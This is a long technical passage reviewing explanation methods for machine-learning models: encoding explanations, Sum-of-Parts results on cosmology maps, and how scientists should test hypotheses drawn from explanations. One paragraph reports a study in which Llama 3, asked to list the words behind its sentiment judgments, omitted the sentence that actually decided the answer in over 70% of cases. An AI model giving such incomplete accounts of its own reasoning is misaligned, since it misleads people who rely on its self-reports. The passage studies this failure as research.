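Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned these examples into a general definition. Write $e(x)$ for the set of features that the explanation selects. The explanation encodes if, for some selections $v$ and values $a$ that occur with positive probability, the label $y$ still depends on whether the explanation selected $v$ after one knows that those features have the values $a$. In the simplest case this means

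$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\ e(x) = v) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a).$$

In the two-pixel example, the probability of "different" is 1 on the left and ½ on the right. A model that always selects the same features can't encode information in its selection, because the selection never varies.

Puli and colleagues also analyse a simple version of the troponin problem. Three fair coins $a$, $b$ and $c$ each show 0 or 1. The label copies $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 1$, and copies $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 0$. A reasonable-looking explanation shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$. Given only that $a = 1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. Learning that the explanation chose $a$ raises this to 0.9, because the choice depends on $c$, which the reader never sees.

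ROAR, an older test that removes the selected features and retrains a classifier on the rest, gives this explanation a perfect score, since nothing useful remains once the relevant coin is gone. EVAL-X does better, because Puli and colleagues prove that no encoding explanation can reach its maximum score. However, an encoding explanation can still score higher than a non-encoding one that falls short of the maximum. Their own test, STRIPE-X, therefore subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a constant times the *mutual information* between the selection and the label given the selected values, which is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode.

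They compared the tests on images made of four patches. In each image, a colour determines which of two animal pictures supplies the label, cat or dog. Higher scores are better, and ignoring the image gives a score of −0.69 under EVAL-X.

| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The colour and the relevant picture | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
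| The same picture every time | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the relevant picture | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

Only STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding explanations above both encoding ones. But its scores depend on estimated probabilities, and a large penalty also magnifies errors in those estimates. Puli and colleagues used a penalty constant of 20 throughout.

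REAL-X failed this stricter test. When Puli and colleagues let it select only one patch, it showed only the relevant picture on every image. This is consistent with the earlier simulations, where REAL-X could select several features and so could include the switch. A strict limit on length can cause a method to encode, which is awkward because people want short explanations.

Language models can do the same when they explain their predictions in words. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to identify the sentiment of reviews, such as one that called the day resplendent and the movie hollow, and to list every word it had relied on. Some reviews ended by telling the reader to swap the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

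You and colleagues use a simpler check, in which they train a network to predict the label from the positions of the selected features alone. For groups derived from one gradient-based saliency method, this network identified the class of 13.4% of photographs, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The check can err in both directions. A group that covers a dog has the outline of a dog, which reveals the label but adds no information beyond the visible pixels. In the example with three coins, the selection reveals only $c$, which by itself leaves the label at 50–50, so the check would detect nothing.

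### Training a network to give short reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a network to output each prediction with a *sufficient reason*, which is a set of features that keeps the predicted class the same when the other features change. The other features may take fixed baseline values, random values or any values within a small distance of the original, and the last is the most demanding.

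Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason after training is NP-complete even with a fixed baseline, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Even approximating its size is hard.

Their network instead gives each feature a score between 0 and 1 and keeps those above a threshold. It then runs a second time with the remaining features replaced. Training minimises

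$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}},$$

where the first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises a second run that disagrees with the first, and the third penalises large scores, which keeps the selection small. Without the third term, the network could satisfy the second by selecting everything.

This design doesn't quite fit the definition of a self-attributing model, because the prediction comes from the first run, which uses the full input. Training encourages the selected features to be sufficient but doesn't guarantee it. The same network selects the features and learns to classify the reduced input, much like the joint training in L2X. If a fixed baseline replaces the hidden features, the network may be able to detect which features it kept, and the three terms don't prevent it from using that choice to encode the answer.

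## The Sum-of-Parts model and its cosmology results

Sum-of-Parts freezes the weights of an already trained network, the *backbone*, and trains two modules around it. A *group generator* produces feature groups, and a *group selector* sets how much the backbone's prediction from each group counts. You et al., a team of computer scientists and astrophysicists, used the model to study which parts of a lensing map a network relies on.

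### From an input to a prediction

The model first divides an input into 196 cells. In a photograph, each cell is a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The lensing maps are only 66 pixels across, so their cells are four or five pixels wide.

1. A copy of the backbone's layers gives each cell a list of numbers that reflects the cell and its surroundings. Training can adjust this copy, but not the backbone itself.
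2. The generator takes one cell as a starting point and scores all the cells by how relevant they are to it. The top 20%, about 39 cells, form a group. The generator repeats this from other starting points until it has 20 groups, which can overlap.
3. For each group, the model sets everything outside the group to zero and runs the backbone on the result.
4. The selector gives each group a weight, based on the backbone's internal representation of the masked input.
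5. The model multiplies each group's prediction by its weight and adds up the results.

In symbols,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{20} c_i\,\phi(g_i \odot x),$$

where $\phi$ is the backbone, $c_i$ is the weight of group $i$, and multiplying by the mask $g_i$ keeps the features in the group and sets the others to zero.

The selector computes the weights with a function called *sparsemax*, which makes them add up to 1 and sets many of them to exactly zero. Suppose three groups have scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from each (here 0.3) and replaces negative results with zero, so the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The more common softmax function would give 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20, so the reader would have to inspect three groups instead of two. If the first two groups predict a $\sigma_8$ of 0.80 and 0.90, the model with sparsemax weights predicts 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.83.

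The masks contain only zeros and ones because a small non-zero value would let information from an excluded cell leak through. But binary masks make the generator harder to train. A slight change in its scores usually leaves the same cells in the top 20%, so the prediction doesn't change and training has no gradient to follow. To provide one, You et al. scale each group's term during training by the attention on the cells it keeps minus the attention on those it drops. If the kept cells have 70% of the attention, the factor is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. When a group predicts well, training can increase its factor by moving more attention to the cells it kept.

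### The cost in accuracy

Weiqiu You and colleagues compared Sum-of-Parts with post-hoc methods converted into self-attributing models. They converted each method by keeping the 20% of features it scored highest and running the frozen backbone on only those features. ImageNet-S is a collection of photographs with known object outlines.

| Model | Error rate on ImageNet-S | Mean squared error on lensing maps |
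| --- | --- | --- |
| Backbone with the whole input | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | 0.025 |
| Converted SHAP | 0.306 | 0.028 |
| Converted LIME | 0.327 | 0.049 |
| BagNet | 0.501 | Not tested |

Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error of all the self-attributing models, but its error was nearly three times that of the backbone on both tasks. It misclassified more than a quarter of the photographs, while the backbone misclassified about a tenth. On the lensing maps, its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was about two-thirds larger than the backbone's. This lower accuracy is a disadvantage for scientists who interpret the model to learn about the world, since more accurate models tended to have better explanations in the simulations by Wang and colleagues.

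The advantage over converted SHAP is also uncertain. On the lensing maps, the errors are 0.025 and 0.028, each with a reported uncertainty of 0.002, so the difference is small. Sum-of-Parts can also use more of the input, because its 20 groups could together cover the whole map, while converted SHAP gets a single group covering 20% of it. Both methods use the same amount of computation because the team limited SHAP to 20 runs of the backbone per input, but 20 runs are very few for estimating the Shapley values of so many features.

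You and colleagues also adapted the usual insertion and deletion tests to groups of features. Sum-of-Parts did best on both tests for photographs, but only on insertion for lensing maps. In the deletion test, a model scores well if its predictions get much worse as the most important features are removed. They argue that this is unfair to models that rely on several groups. If a photograph shows many flowers and a model uses only one, deleting that flower ruins its prediction. If a model averages over all the flowers, its prediction barely changes, yet its explanation may be just as faithful. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that several groups can contain much the same information.

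### Can the masks give away the answer?

The generator receives the whole input, so its choice of cells could encode the label. You and colleagues tested for this by training a convolutional network to predict the label from the masks alone. The network was right 0.10% of the time with masks from Sum-of-Parts, no better than guessing, and 13.40% of the time with masks from FullGrad, a converted gradient method.

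The result depends on which model makes the predictions. A simple linear model was right 2.62% of the time with the Sum-of-Parts masks, about 26 times the rate for guessing. Its accuracy with masks from the other methods ranged from 0.15% to 3.61%, so Sum-of-Parts was not unusual. Some of the information in the masks may just be the outline of the object, which is harmless. But the linear model used information that the convolutional network couldn't use, so the network's failure doesn't prove that the masks contain no information.

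The team ran this test only on photographs. In a lensing map, a mask that follows the underdense regions shows their size and arrangement, which may itself help identify the simulated universe.

Testing the masks also can't detect information in the weights. Suppose one group always predicts an $\Omega_m$ of 0.2 and another always predicts 0.4, whatever the map looks like. The selector can still produce any value in between by changing the weights. Any information about the universe would then come from the weights, because the groups' predictions never change. Comparing the model's error with that of a plain average of the same 20 predictions would show how much the weights contribute.

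This trick is impossible when one group has all the weight, because the model's prediction is then just the backbone's output for that group. But the selector could still pick whichever group happened to give the right value.

### The findings about voids and clusters

The maps came from CosmoGridV1, a set of simulated universes with different values of $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$. As the backbone, the team trained a convolutional network with the design from Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues' saliency study. They then labelled the groups as voids or clusters and measured how much weight each kind received. The table gives the average weights from this version of the work and from an earlier one, *Sum-of-Parts Models* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023).

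| Version | Voids, $\Omega_m$ | Voids, $\sigma_8$ | Clusters, $\Omega_m$ | Clusters, $\sigma_8$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 55.4% | 54.0% | 8.8% | 14.8% |
| 2025 | 50.7% | 41.5% | 34.0% | 28.5% |

In both versions, many voids had a weight of 100%, meaning the model based its whole prediction on a single group of mostly underdense cells.

The greater weight of voids matches the saliency study, which attributed most of the prediction to underdense regions in noise-free maps. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two studies used different explanation methods and simulations, but the confirmation is not fully independent, since both used the same network design.

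The comparison between the two parameters is new. Voids had more weight for $\Omega_m$ than for $\sigma_8$ in both versions, but the gap grew from 1.4 percentage points in 2023 to 9.2 in 2025.

The 2023 version reported as a new finding that clusters matter more for $\sigma_8$ than for $\Omega_m$. You and colleagues noted that this fits what cosmologists know, since rare, very dense clusters are especially sensitive to $\sigma_8$. In the 2025 version, clusters instead had more weight for $\Omega_m$.

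In 2023 the team divided each map into segments that follow the contours of the density, and in 2025 it used a regular grid. It also changed the definitions of voids and clusters. Any of these changes, or chance variation in training, could have reversed the order. The first result wasn't reproduced with the new method, even though it had a convincing physical explanation.

### What counts as a void

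The 2025 version defines voids and clusters more loosely than cosmologists usually do. A group counts as a void if more than 60% of its pixels are below the map's average and its pixel values add up to less than zero. It counts as a cluster if more than 1.5% of its pixels exceed the average by over three standard deviations.

A group that covers 20% of a map has about 871 pixels, so 14 very bright ones are enough for it to count as a cluster, whatever the other 857 contain. The cells of a void also don't have to be next to each other.

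A group can be both a void and a cluster. Suppose 850 of its pixels are 0.4 standard deviations below average, and the other 21 lie on bright peaks 4 standard deviations above it. The group is a void because about 98% of its pixels are below average and its total is −340 + 84 = −256. It is also a cluster because 2.4% of its pixels are very bright. If the model gives this group all the weight, the backbone may have based its prediction on the bright pixels, the faint ones, or the contrast between them.

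Judging the weight on voids requires knowing what share of all pixels in a map are below average. This share must be more than half in a map with a few very bright peaks, but You and colleagues do not report it. Cosmologists often approximate the values in a lensing map with a *lognormal* distribution, which has many slightly low values and a few very high ones. If 60% of the values in such a distribution are below the average, about 1.6% are more than three standard deviations above it. A group chosen at random from such a map would, on average, fall almost exactly at both of the team's thresholds, so it would often count as a void, a cluster or both. The real maps may be less skewed, in which case random groups would qualify less often.

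The groups from Sum-of-Parts fit the definitions better than those from other methods. Their purity score, which is based on the same thresholds, was 0.65, compared with 0.53 for the next best method. A score for randomly chosen groups would make these numbers easier to interpret.

Weiqiu You and colleagues ask whether it is surprising that voids perform better than clusters, since voids cover much more of the sky. Retraining experiments by Lahiry and colleagues suggest that this larger area explains much of the difference.

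### Masked maps, simulated maps and real ones

The backbone was trained on complete maps, but inside Sum-of-Parts it receives maps with 80% of the area set to zero. Networks can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. You et al. acknowledge this risk but argue that it is smaller for lensing maps than for photographs. This is plausible because zero is close to the average value in a lensing map, whereas natural photographs don't have a uniform patch covering most of the scene.

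Even so, no complete map is perfectly flat over most of its area. If the generator kept 20% of the pixels at random, the average squared value would fall to a fifth, and the typical fluctuation to about 45% of its original size. A backbone that estimated $\sigma_8$ partly from the overall size of the fluctuations would then give too low a value. Training therefore favours groups that still let this particular backbone predict well after masking, and these may not be the most informative groups. Voids could have an advantage because their values are already close to zero, so masking their surroundings creates only small steps at the edges. Training the backbone on masked maps as well as complete ones would help to show whether voids are favoured for their information or because masking around them disrupts the backbone less.

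Noise is a bigger obstacle to using the findings. The 2023 version states that the maps are noiseless, and the appendix to the 2025 version still lists noise and measurement artefacts as things to explore. In the saliency study, noise moved most of the attribution away from underdense regions, so the greater weight on voids may disappear in real survey maps.

You et al. describe their results as insights about galaxy formation, which goes too far. The simulations follow particles of matter moving under gravity, and the maps show matter, not galaxies. The findings concern which regions of those maps a network used to estimate two parameters.

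### What the guarantee covers

In Sum-of-Parts, the contributions always add up to the prediction, and the backbone's output for a group cannot depend on anything outside that group. If no group with a non-zero weight contains a hospital tag, for example, then none of the predictions that make up the final answer used it. (The tag could still have affected which groups the generator proposed or how the selector weighted them.)

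The design also defines an absent feature as one set to zero. This zeroing is part of the model, so it can make the predictions worse but can't make the explanation of them wrong.

However, a weight doesn't measure how much a group influenced the prediction. If a void and a cluster both lead the backbone to predict an $\Omega_m$ of 0.30, the model predicts 0.30 however the weight is split between them, even if one group is removed and the other gets all the weight. So a weight of 50.7% on voids does not mean that voids determined half of the answer.

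The theorem that groups can achieve zero insertion and deletion error also doesn't apply directly to Sum-of-Parts. The theorem allows each group to contribute any amount, but Sum-of-Parts takes a weighted average of the frozen backbone's outputs. Suppose the backbone computes $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ and all three features equal 1, so the right answer is 2. The backbone outputs 1 when given only the first two features and 1 when given only the last two, so any weighted average of these outputs is 1. The theorem is a good argument for using groups, but it doesn't guarantee that this model will be accurate or find the right groups.

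Several of the problems that affect faithful post-hoc explanations remain:

- **Shortcuts.** If the model recognises wolves by the snow, a high weight on a group of snowy cells will be a correct account of it. The groups may help a reader notice. On ImageNet-S, they contained more of the object when the prediction was right than when it was wrong, although this was true of the other methods too.
- **Correlated features.** If two regions carry the same information, the selector can put all the weight on one. The other will then have a weight of zero even though it is just as informative about the universe.
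- **Equally good groupings.** Another training run might find different groups that predict equally well. The reversal for clusters makes this a practical concern, and reporting the weights from several runs would show how stable they are.

The backbone is also still a black box within each group, so knowing that it used a particular void doesn't show whether the void's depth, size or shape mattered.

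### Later work

All five members of the team later contributed to *The FIX Benchmark* (2024), which scores how well feature groups match concepts that experts already use. For lensing maps, a group scores higher if it is purely void or purely cluster than if it mixes the two. This addresses the problem of mixed groups. But the score measures how easily a cosmologist can interpret a group, not whether the group is informative, so a group that revealed an unfamiliar kind of structure could score badly. *T-FIX* (2025) extends this to written explanations.

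Cosmologists are also building their own tools. *SkyExplain* (Cañas-Herrera, 2026) presents an open-source framework for interpreting networks trained on cosmological data, including simulated maps of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. It is a separate project on a different kind of map, so it doesn't test the void and cluster findings. Another team could test them more directly by training Sum-of-Parts on noisy maps from different simulations and comparing the weights with those of random groups.

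## Testing a hypothesis that came from an explanation

The claim that voids carry more information than clusters is still a hypothesis, like most of what scientists infer from trained models. Some philosophers argue that faulty explanations do little harm because testing will catch the false hypotheses. Others reply that false leads cost money, that researchers in many fields never run the tests, and that people accept plausible stories too easily.

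### Does it matter where a hypothesis came from?

Philosophers of science distinguish the *context of discovery*, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the *context of justification*, in which people establish whether it is true. Duede (2022) uses this distinction in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* to defend the use of networks that nobody understands. In Duede's view, opacity is a problem when scientists treat a network's output as a finding. If the output only points them to a promising idea, they can justify the idea by other means.

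The knot theorem fits this account. Duede adds that even the saliency scores only saved computing time, because the mathematicians could have searched for the most predictive combination of inputs. That is true for the knot theorem, where 12 inputs give only 220 sets of three. But a stretch of 1,000 DNA bases contains about 166 million sets of three, so an attribution that narrows the search there is more than a convenience.

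Oh (2024) argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that scientists can learn from approximate explanations even when these misdescribe the model, just as they learn from simplified scientific models, provided they state the limits and test the resulting hypotheses. Oh calls this *bounded factivity*. Oh answers the objection that people read their own beliefs into explanations by arguing that human experts have the same bias and that science has developed ways of managing it.

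The comparison with simplified models is doubtful. A physicist who chooses to ignore friction knows that a real ball will roll less far than the calculation predicts, but a scientist who reads a saliency map usually knows neither the size nor the direction of its errors. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, found that the distortions in leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations do not qualify as legitimate idealisations. Oh also concedes that bounded factivity has no measurable criteria yet, so a scientist can't check whether an explanation stays within its bounds.

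*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) responds directly to Duede. Its main example is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structure, which sometimes predicts a compact shape for a part of a protein that has no fixed shape. A separate part of the network estimates how accurate each region of the predicted structure is, so biologists can avoid relying on regions with low scores. This filtering happens before any experiment but makes biologists' conclusions more reliable, so discovery and justification are harder to separate than Duede suggests. The paper adds that such filters depend on established knowledge, which is a limitation for scientists looking for something new.

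### The dispute over aftershocks

Duede's other example is *Deep learning of aftershock patterns* (DeVries et al., 2018), which trained a network on more than 131,000 pairs of main shocks and aftershocks to predict where aftershocks will occur. The standard guide to aftershock locations is *Coulomb failure stress change*, which estimates whether a large earthquake has pushed nearby faults closer to slipping. The network's AUROC on new pairs was 0.849, compared with 0.583 for Coulomb stress.

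To explain the network, the group compared its predictions with maps of known physical quantities. Three simple measures of the change in stress accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede presents this as new physical insight and argues that the justification for the improved theory doesn't depend on how the network worked.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, dispute the network's contribution. They matched its score using a logistic regression on a single stress measure, with two parameters compared to the network's 13,451. They also point out that members of the network's team had published similar scores for the same stress measures in 2017, before the network existed. Adding six of the network's 12 inputs gives one of these measures, the sum of the absolute stress components.

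The data scientist Rajiv Shah complained of *data leakage*, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training. According to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), Shah asked *Nature* for a correction. The journal declined, replying that the study's main concern was insight into nature and not "details of the algorithm design". This is Duede's defence in practice, but a leak would have undermined the insight too, because the network's high score was the reason to look for better physics. If a leak had produced that score, there would have been nothing to explain. However, a model with two adjustable numbers scored equally well. Such a model has very little room to exploit a leak, which suggests that the gap was real.

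Brendan Meade, one of the team, replied to Mignan and Broccardo that the paper itself had reported that a simpler model could closely approximate the network. That is fair, but a simpler model can also suggest different physics. Mignan and Broccardo reached an AUROC of 0.86 using only the distance from the rupture and the average slip (how far the two sides of the fault moved). Nobody could tell from these scores whether stress was a better guide than distance.

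Sharma, Hainzl and colleagues (2020) later tested the hypothesis in *Is Coulomb Stress the Best Choice for Aftershock Forecasting?* They used 289 reconstructions of how faults had slipped to test how well each approach estimated both the presence and the number of aftershocks. The simple stress measures did better than both Coulomb stress and the model based on distance and slip, so the hypothesis passed a test that did not rely on the network, as Duede's argument requires. However, the reconstructions came from the same database that Mignan and Broccardo used, so an error in that database could have affected both studies.

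The models had an AUROC of 0.85, but only 5.4% of the places where they predicted aftershocks had any. Aftershocks occur in a small share of places, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than correct predictions. Likewise, if few of the hypotheses being tested are true, a modest rate of false positives can produce more false findings than true ones.

### How many flagged hypotheses are true?

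Suppose scientists have 100 candidate hypotheses, of which 5 are true, and attributions flag 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The flagged set then contains 4 true hypotheses and 19 false ones, so only 4 of 23, or 17%, are true.

The scientists then run an independent test with 80% *power* (it passes 80% of true hypotheses) and a false-positive rate of 5%. On average, 3.2 true and 0.95 false hypotheses pass, so about 77% of the survivors are true. In terms of odds,

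$$\underbrace{\frac{5}{95}}_{\text{at the start}} \times \underbrace{\frac{0.80}{0.20}}_{\text{attribution}} \times \underbrace{\frac{0.80}{0.05}}_{\text{test}} = \frac{64}{19}.$$

The attribution multiplies the odds by 4 and the test multiplies them by 16. The table shows what happens with the same test if the attributions are better or worse.

| Which hypotheses the scientists test | Tests | True ones that pass | False ones that pass | Share true |
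| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 | 100 | 4 | 4.75 | 46% |
| A random 20% | 20 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 46% |
| Attributions flag 80% of true, 20% of false | 23 | 3.2 | 0.95 | 77% |
| Attributions flag 80% of true, 5% of false | 8.75 | 3.2 | 0.24 | 93% |

These figures support part of each side's case. Attributions that are wrong far more often than right are still very useful, because they reduce the number of tests from 100 to 23 and lose only one of the five true hypotheses. But the quality of the attributions still matters, even when every hypothesis they suggest is tested. If they are no better than random choice, more than half of the hypotheses that pass are false. At $10,000 a test, each true finding also costs $250,000 with random attributions, compared with about $72,000 with those in the third row.

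Duede's argument is therefore strongest in mathematics. A correct proof has a false-positive rate of zero, so a proved hypothesis is true however bad the attributions that suggested it were. A statistical test can produce false positives, so the quality of the explanation affects how much one should believe the result.

The starting odds matter even more, and nobody knows them. If only 1 in 1,000 candidates were true, which is possible when the candidates are genes or pixels, 6% of those that passed the same attribution and test would be true. A second test whose errors were independent of the first's would raise this to about 51%. If the same confounder biased both tests, the second would add much less.

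### Plausible stories as a weak test

Where experiments are slow or impossible, scientists often ask experts whether a hypothesis makes sense. If experts find 80% of true hypotheses plausible and 60% of false ones, their approval raises the odds that a hypothesis is true by a factor of only 1.33. The share of true hypotheses among those flagged then rises from 17% to 22%.

A false-positive rate of 60% may be plausible in scans that search whole genomes for signs of natural selection, a problem Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues address in *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling*. Such a scan produces a long list of places in the genome, and researchers can then look up what the genes there do. The University of Lausanne's summary of the work, *Where there is life there is wishful thinking* (2013), explains that it is fairly easy to tell a meaningful story about a false positive because every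 gene has some link to an important biological process. There is also no accepted measure of how much sense a random list of genes would make.

Researchers could give experts a mixture of real results and randomly chosen features, without saying which is which, and count how many of the random ones the experts find plausible. If the count is high, an expert's approval is weak evidence for a finding.

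### Why the same data cannot confirm the hypothesis

The calculation above assumed an independent test. A false-positive rate of 5% means that if someone chooses a false hypothesis before seeing the data, 1 dataset in 20 will support it by chance. The rate does not apply if they chose the hypothesis because the same data supported it.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 measurements of independent noise. The chance that at least one is significantly associated with the outcome at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. A model trained on these data will tend to rely on the measurements with the strongest accidental associations, and attributions will give them high scores. If the scientist then tests the highest-scoring measurement on the same data, it will nearly always pass. Since nearly every hypothesis passes this test, whether true or false, passing it barely changes the probability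 that a hypothesis is true. In the earlier example, the share of true hypotheses would stay near 17%.

Statisticians can correct for testing 100 measurements by demanding stronger evidence for each. This is difficult when the hypothesis came from an explanation, because nobody can list every hypothesis the researcher might have proposed instead. For example, someone who looked at a saliency map of a retina and proposed that men have more vessel branches might have proposed something about colour or width if the data had been slightly different.

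*Sample splitting* avoids the problem:

1. Divide the cases into two parts at random before looking at any outcomes.
2. Use only the first part to train models, compute attributions and form a hypothesis.
3. Write down the hypothesis and the exact test.
4. Run the test once on the second part.

Because the second part did not influence the choice, a false hypothesis again has a 5% chance of passing. With five hypotheses, testing each at the 1% level limits the chance of any false positive to at most 5%.

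Researchers often can't test the hypothesis on the held-out data they used to check the model's accuracy. They may have already used those data to choose among models, and permutation importance uses the held-out outcomes directly. It is safer to set aside a third portion of the data, as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with their 19,009 untouched cases.

The split also has to keep related cases together. If one of a patient's eyes is in the first part and the other is in the second, the second part isn't really new data. The same problem arises when locations around one earthquake, or reactions that share an additive, are divided between the two parts.

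Splitting the data reduces the test's power, from 80% on all the data to about 51% on half of them, for example. Scientists with small datasets are therefore tempted to skip the split, although their models are also the most likely to pick up chance patterns.

Oh's main example of good practice is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues. They trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue, and explanations of the networks' predictions highlighted fat cells, among other features. The researchers then measured the distance from fat cells to the *islets*, the clusters of cells that make insulin and other hormones. The distance was shorter in people with diabetes, even after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. Those adjustments deal with some confounders but not with the reuse of data. The evidence would be stronger if the measurements came from patients whose images had not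 been given to the networks, but Oh does not say whether they did.

### Tests in order of cost

Sample splitting protects only against chance findings. If the whole dataset contains an artefact, such as the normalisation error in the cancer microbiome study, both parts contain it, and the scientist needs other tests to catch such errors. The steps below start after the scientist has set aside the data for confirmation, and the first three need only a computer.

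1. **Shuffle the outcomes.** Reassign the outcomes to the cases at random, then repeat everything from training to attribution, for example 99 times. If the highest score on the real data exceeds the highest score in every shuffled run, chance alone would produce that result only once in 100 times. This rules out patterns that the procedure generates from noise. It also exposes a saliency method that outlines the same bright objects whatever the outcomes are.

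2. **Plant an answer.** Keep the real inputs, but calculate new outcomes from a few chosen features and add realistic noise. Then check whether the procedure finds those features. This rules out a method that cannot detect the kind of effect in question, or a dataset too small to reveal it. The simulation should include a near-copy of one true feature and a feature that only cancels noise, since both can mislead a faithful attribution.

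3. **Retrain and compare.** Train again with different starting weights, resampled cases and other kinds of model. This rules out an accident of one fitted model. Disagreement between the explanations is a useful warning about rankings, as Wang and colleagues found in their simulations.

4. **Use new data from another source.** Test the written hypothesis on the data set aside, then on data from a different laboratory, hospital or instrument. The first test guards against chance, and the second can rule out shortcuts peculiar to one dataset.

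5. **Intervene, or prove the claim.** Change the named property, change nothing else, and see whether the outcome changes. This rules out a confounder that was present in every dataset. In mathematics, a proof covers cases that no sample contains, like the rare knots that forced Davies and colleagues to repair their first conjecture.

Shuffling the outcomes won't reveal a shortcut, because it breaks every link between the features and the outcome, including the link between a hospital tag and the disease. Replacing the features with random numbers, as Chuang and Keiser did with the chemistry data, checks for one kind of shortcut that shuffling misses.

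Planting known effects many times also gives rough estimates of the shares of true and false features that the attributions flag, both of which the calculation above uses. If the attributions flag 30% of true features and 20% of false ones, rather than 80% and 20%, the scores are hardly worth following up. These estimates depend on how closely the planted effects resemble real ones, and simulations can't estimate the share of hypotheses that are true at the start.

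A failure in the first three steps removes a reason to believe the hypothesis but is not evidence against it. For example, if two features carry the same information, retrained models may switch between them even though both are associated with the outcome. A failure in step 4 or 5 is evidence against the hypothesis, provided the test had enough statistical power.

In some fields, researchers can't test a hypothesis by intervening. Seismologists can't move a fault to see where aftershocks occur, so their evidence has to come from new earthquakes and physical theory. They can reasonably claim that a stress measure forecasts aftershocks well, but it is harder to establish that the measure describes what triggers them.

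### Mengaldo's three requirements

Mengaldo proposes a shorter list of conditions that an explanation must meet before scientists try to learn from it:

- *Accuracy*: it correctly identifies the data that the model relied on.
- *Reproducibility*: the same task gives the same explanation again, at least statistically.
- *Understandability*: experts can relate it to what they already know.

He calls these necessary but not sufficient, and also assumes that the model is causal and has learned something real about the phenomenon. He acknowledges that the patterns a model finds may be spurious and lead scientists to pursue the wrong answers.

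Whether an explanation leads to a true finding depends mostly on the assumption that the model is causal. An explanation can meet all three requirements and still produce a false finding if the model has learned an artefact. In the cancer microbiome study, the importance rankings were accurate, the normalisation error was so regular that retraining would probably have reproduced them, and biologists could readily understand a claim about *Streptococcus* in tumours. To verify that a model is causal, scientists would need much of the knowledge they hope to get from it.

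The requirements may also not be necessary. Delavari and colleagues used a saliency method with known faults in their study of retinas, yet several of their hypotheses held up in new photographs.

*Review of “Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science”* raises similar concerns. In Mengaldo's scheme, an explanation either yields nothing new or leads to new knowledge. The reviewer points out that it can also lead to false "knowledge", and asks how scientists should tell the difference, especially when a finding doesn't connect well with what they know. The reviewer also asks how anyone would measure the three requirements.

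Researchers can use planted answers and retraining to measure accuracy and reproducibility, at least partly. Understandability helps them turn a pattern into a testable hypothesis, but it is weak evidence that the hypothesis is true, because a false explanation can be as easy to understand as a true one.

The reviewer also points out that comparing an explanation with human knowledge shows only why people *think* certain data mattered, not why the model relied on them. In one of Mengaldo's own examples, a network identifies a heart condition from an electrocardiogram, and the explanation highlights a broadened wave that doctors regard as a hallmark of the condition. As with the retinas, the highlighting does not show which property of that stretch the network used, so it does not establish that the network recognised the hallmark.

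### How researchers check explanations in practice

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and asked each about a recent project. Understanding patterns in data was a main goal for 58.8% of them. The same share wanted to increase trust, and slightly fewer wanted to find faults in models. Using explanations to learn about the world is therefore common, at least in this group.

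The checks were uneven. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Response | Share | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compared the explanation with expert knowledge | 44.1% | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks | 38.2% | 13 |
| Used quantitative measures | 35.3% | 12 |
| Did not check faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% | 8 |
| Ran a study with users | 11.8% | 4 |

Respondents most often checked explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge, which favours familiar results and cannot confirm a new one. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. They chose their methods mostly for ease of use (52.9%) or popularity (47.1%), and only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind the method.

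The survey is too small to give precise rates. Even in a random sample, 8 of 34 people would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 40%. This sample was not random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. The 8 people who skipped the faithfulness check or assumed faithfulness also might not include any of the 20 who wanted to understand data, so the survey doesn't establish that scientists in particular neglect the check. These questions also don't cover whether anyone later tested the hypothesis on new data.

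About three-quarters of the respondents found explanations at least moderately helpful. That could mean the explanations led to useful ideas, or only that they agreed with what the respondents already believed.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to spend less effort on new explanation methods and more on defining what an explanation is for and how to evaluate it. Their checklist for papers includes a precise definition, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a clear use, and an evaluation in the setting where people will use the explanation. Refutable claims matter most for a scientist who is using a model to find hypotheses. "The network attends to the vessels" is hard to refute as a statement about eyes. A scientist could instead use another 400 photographs to test whether men have more vessel branches than women.
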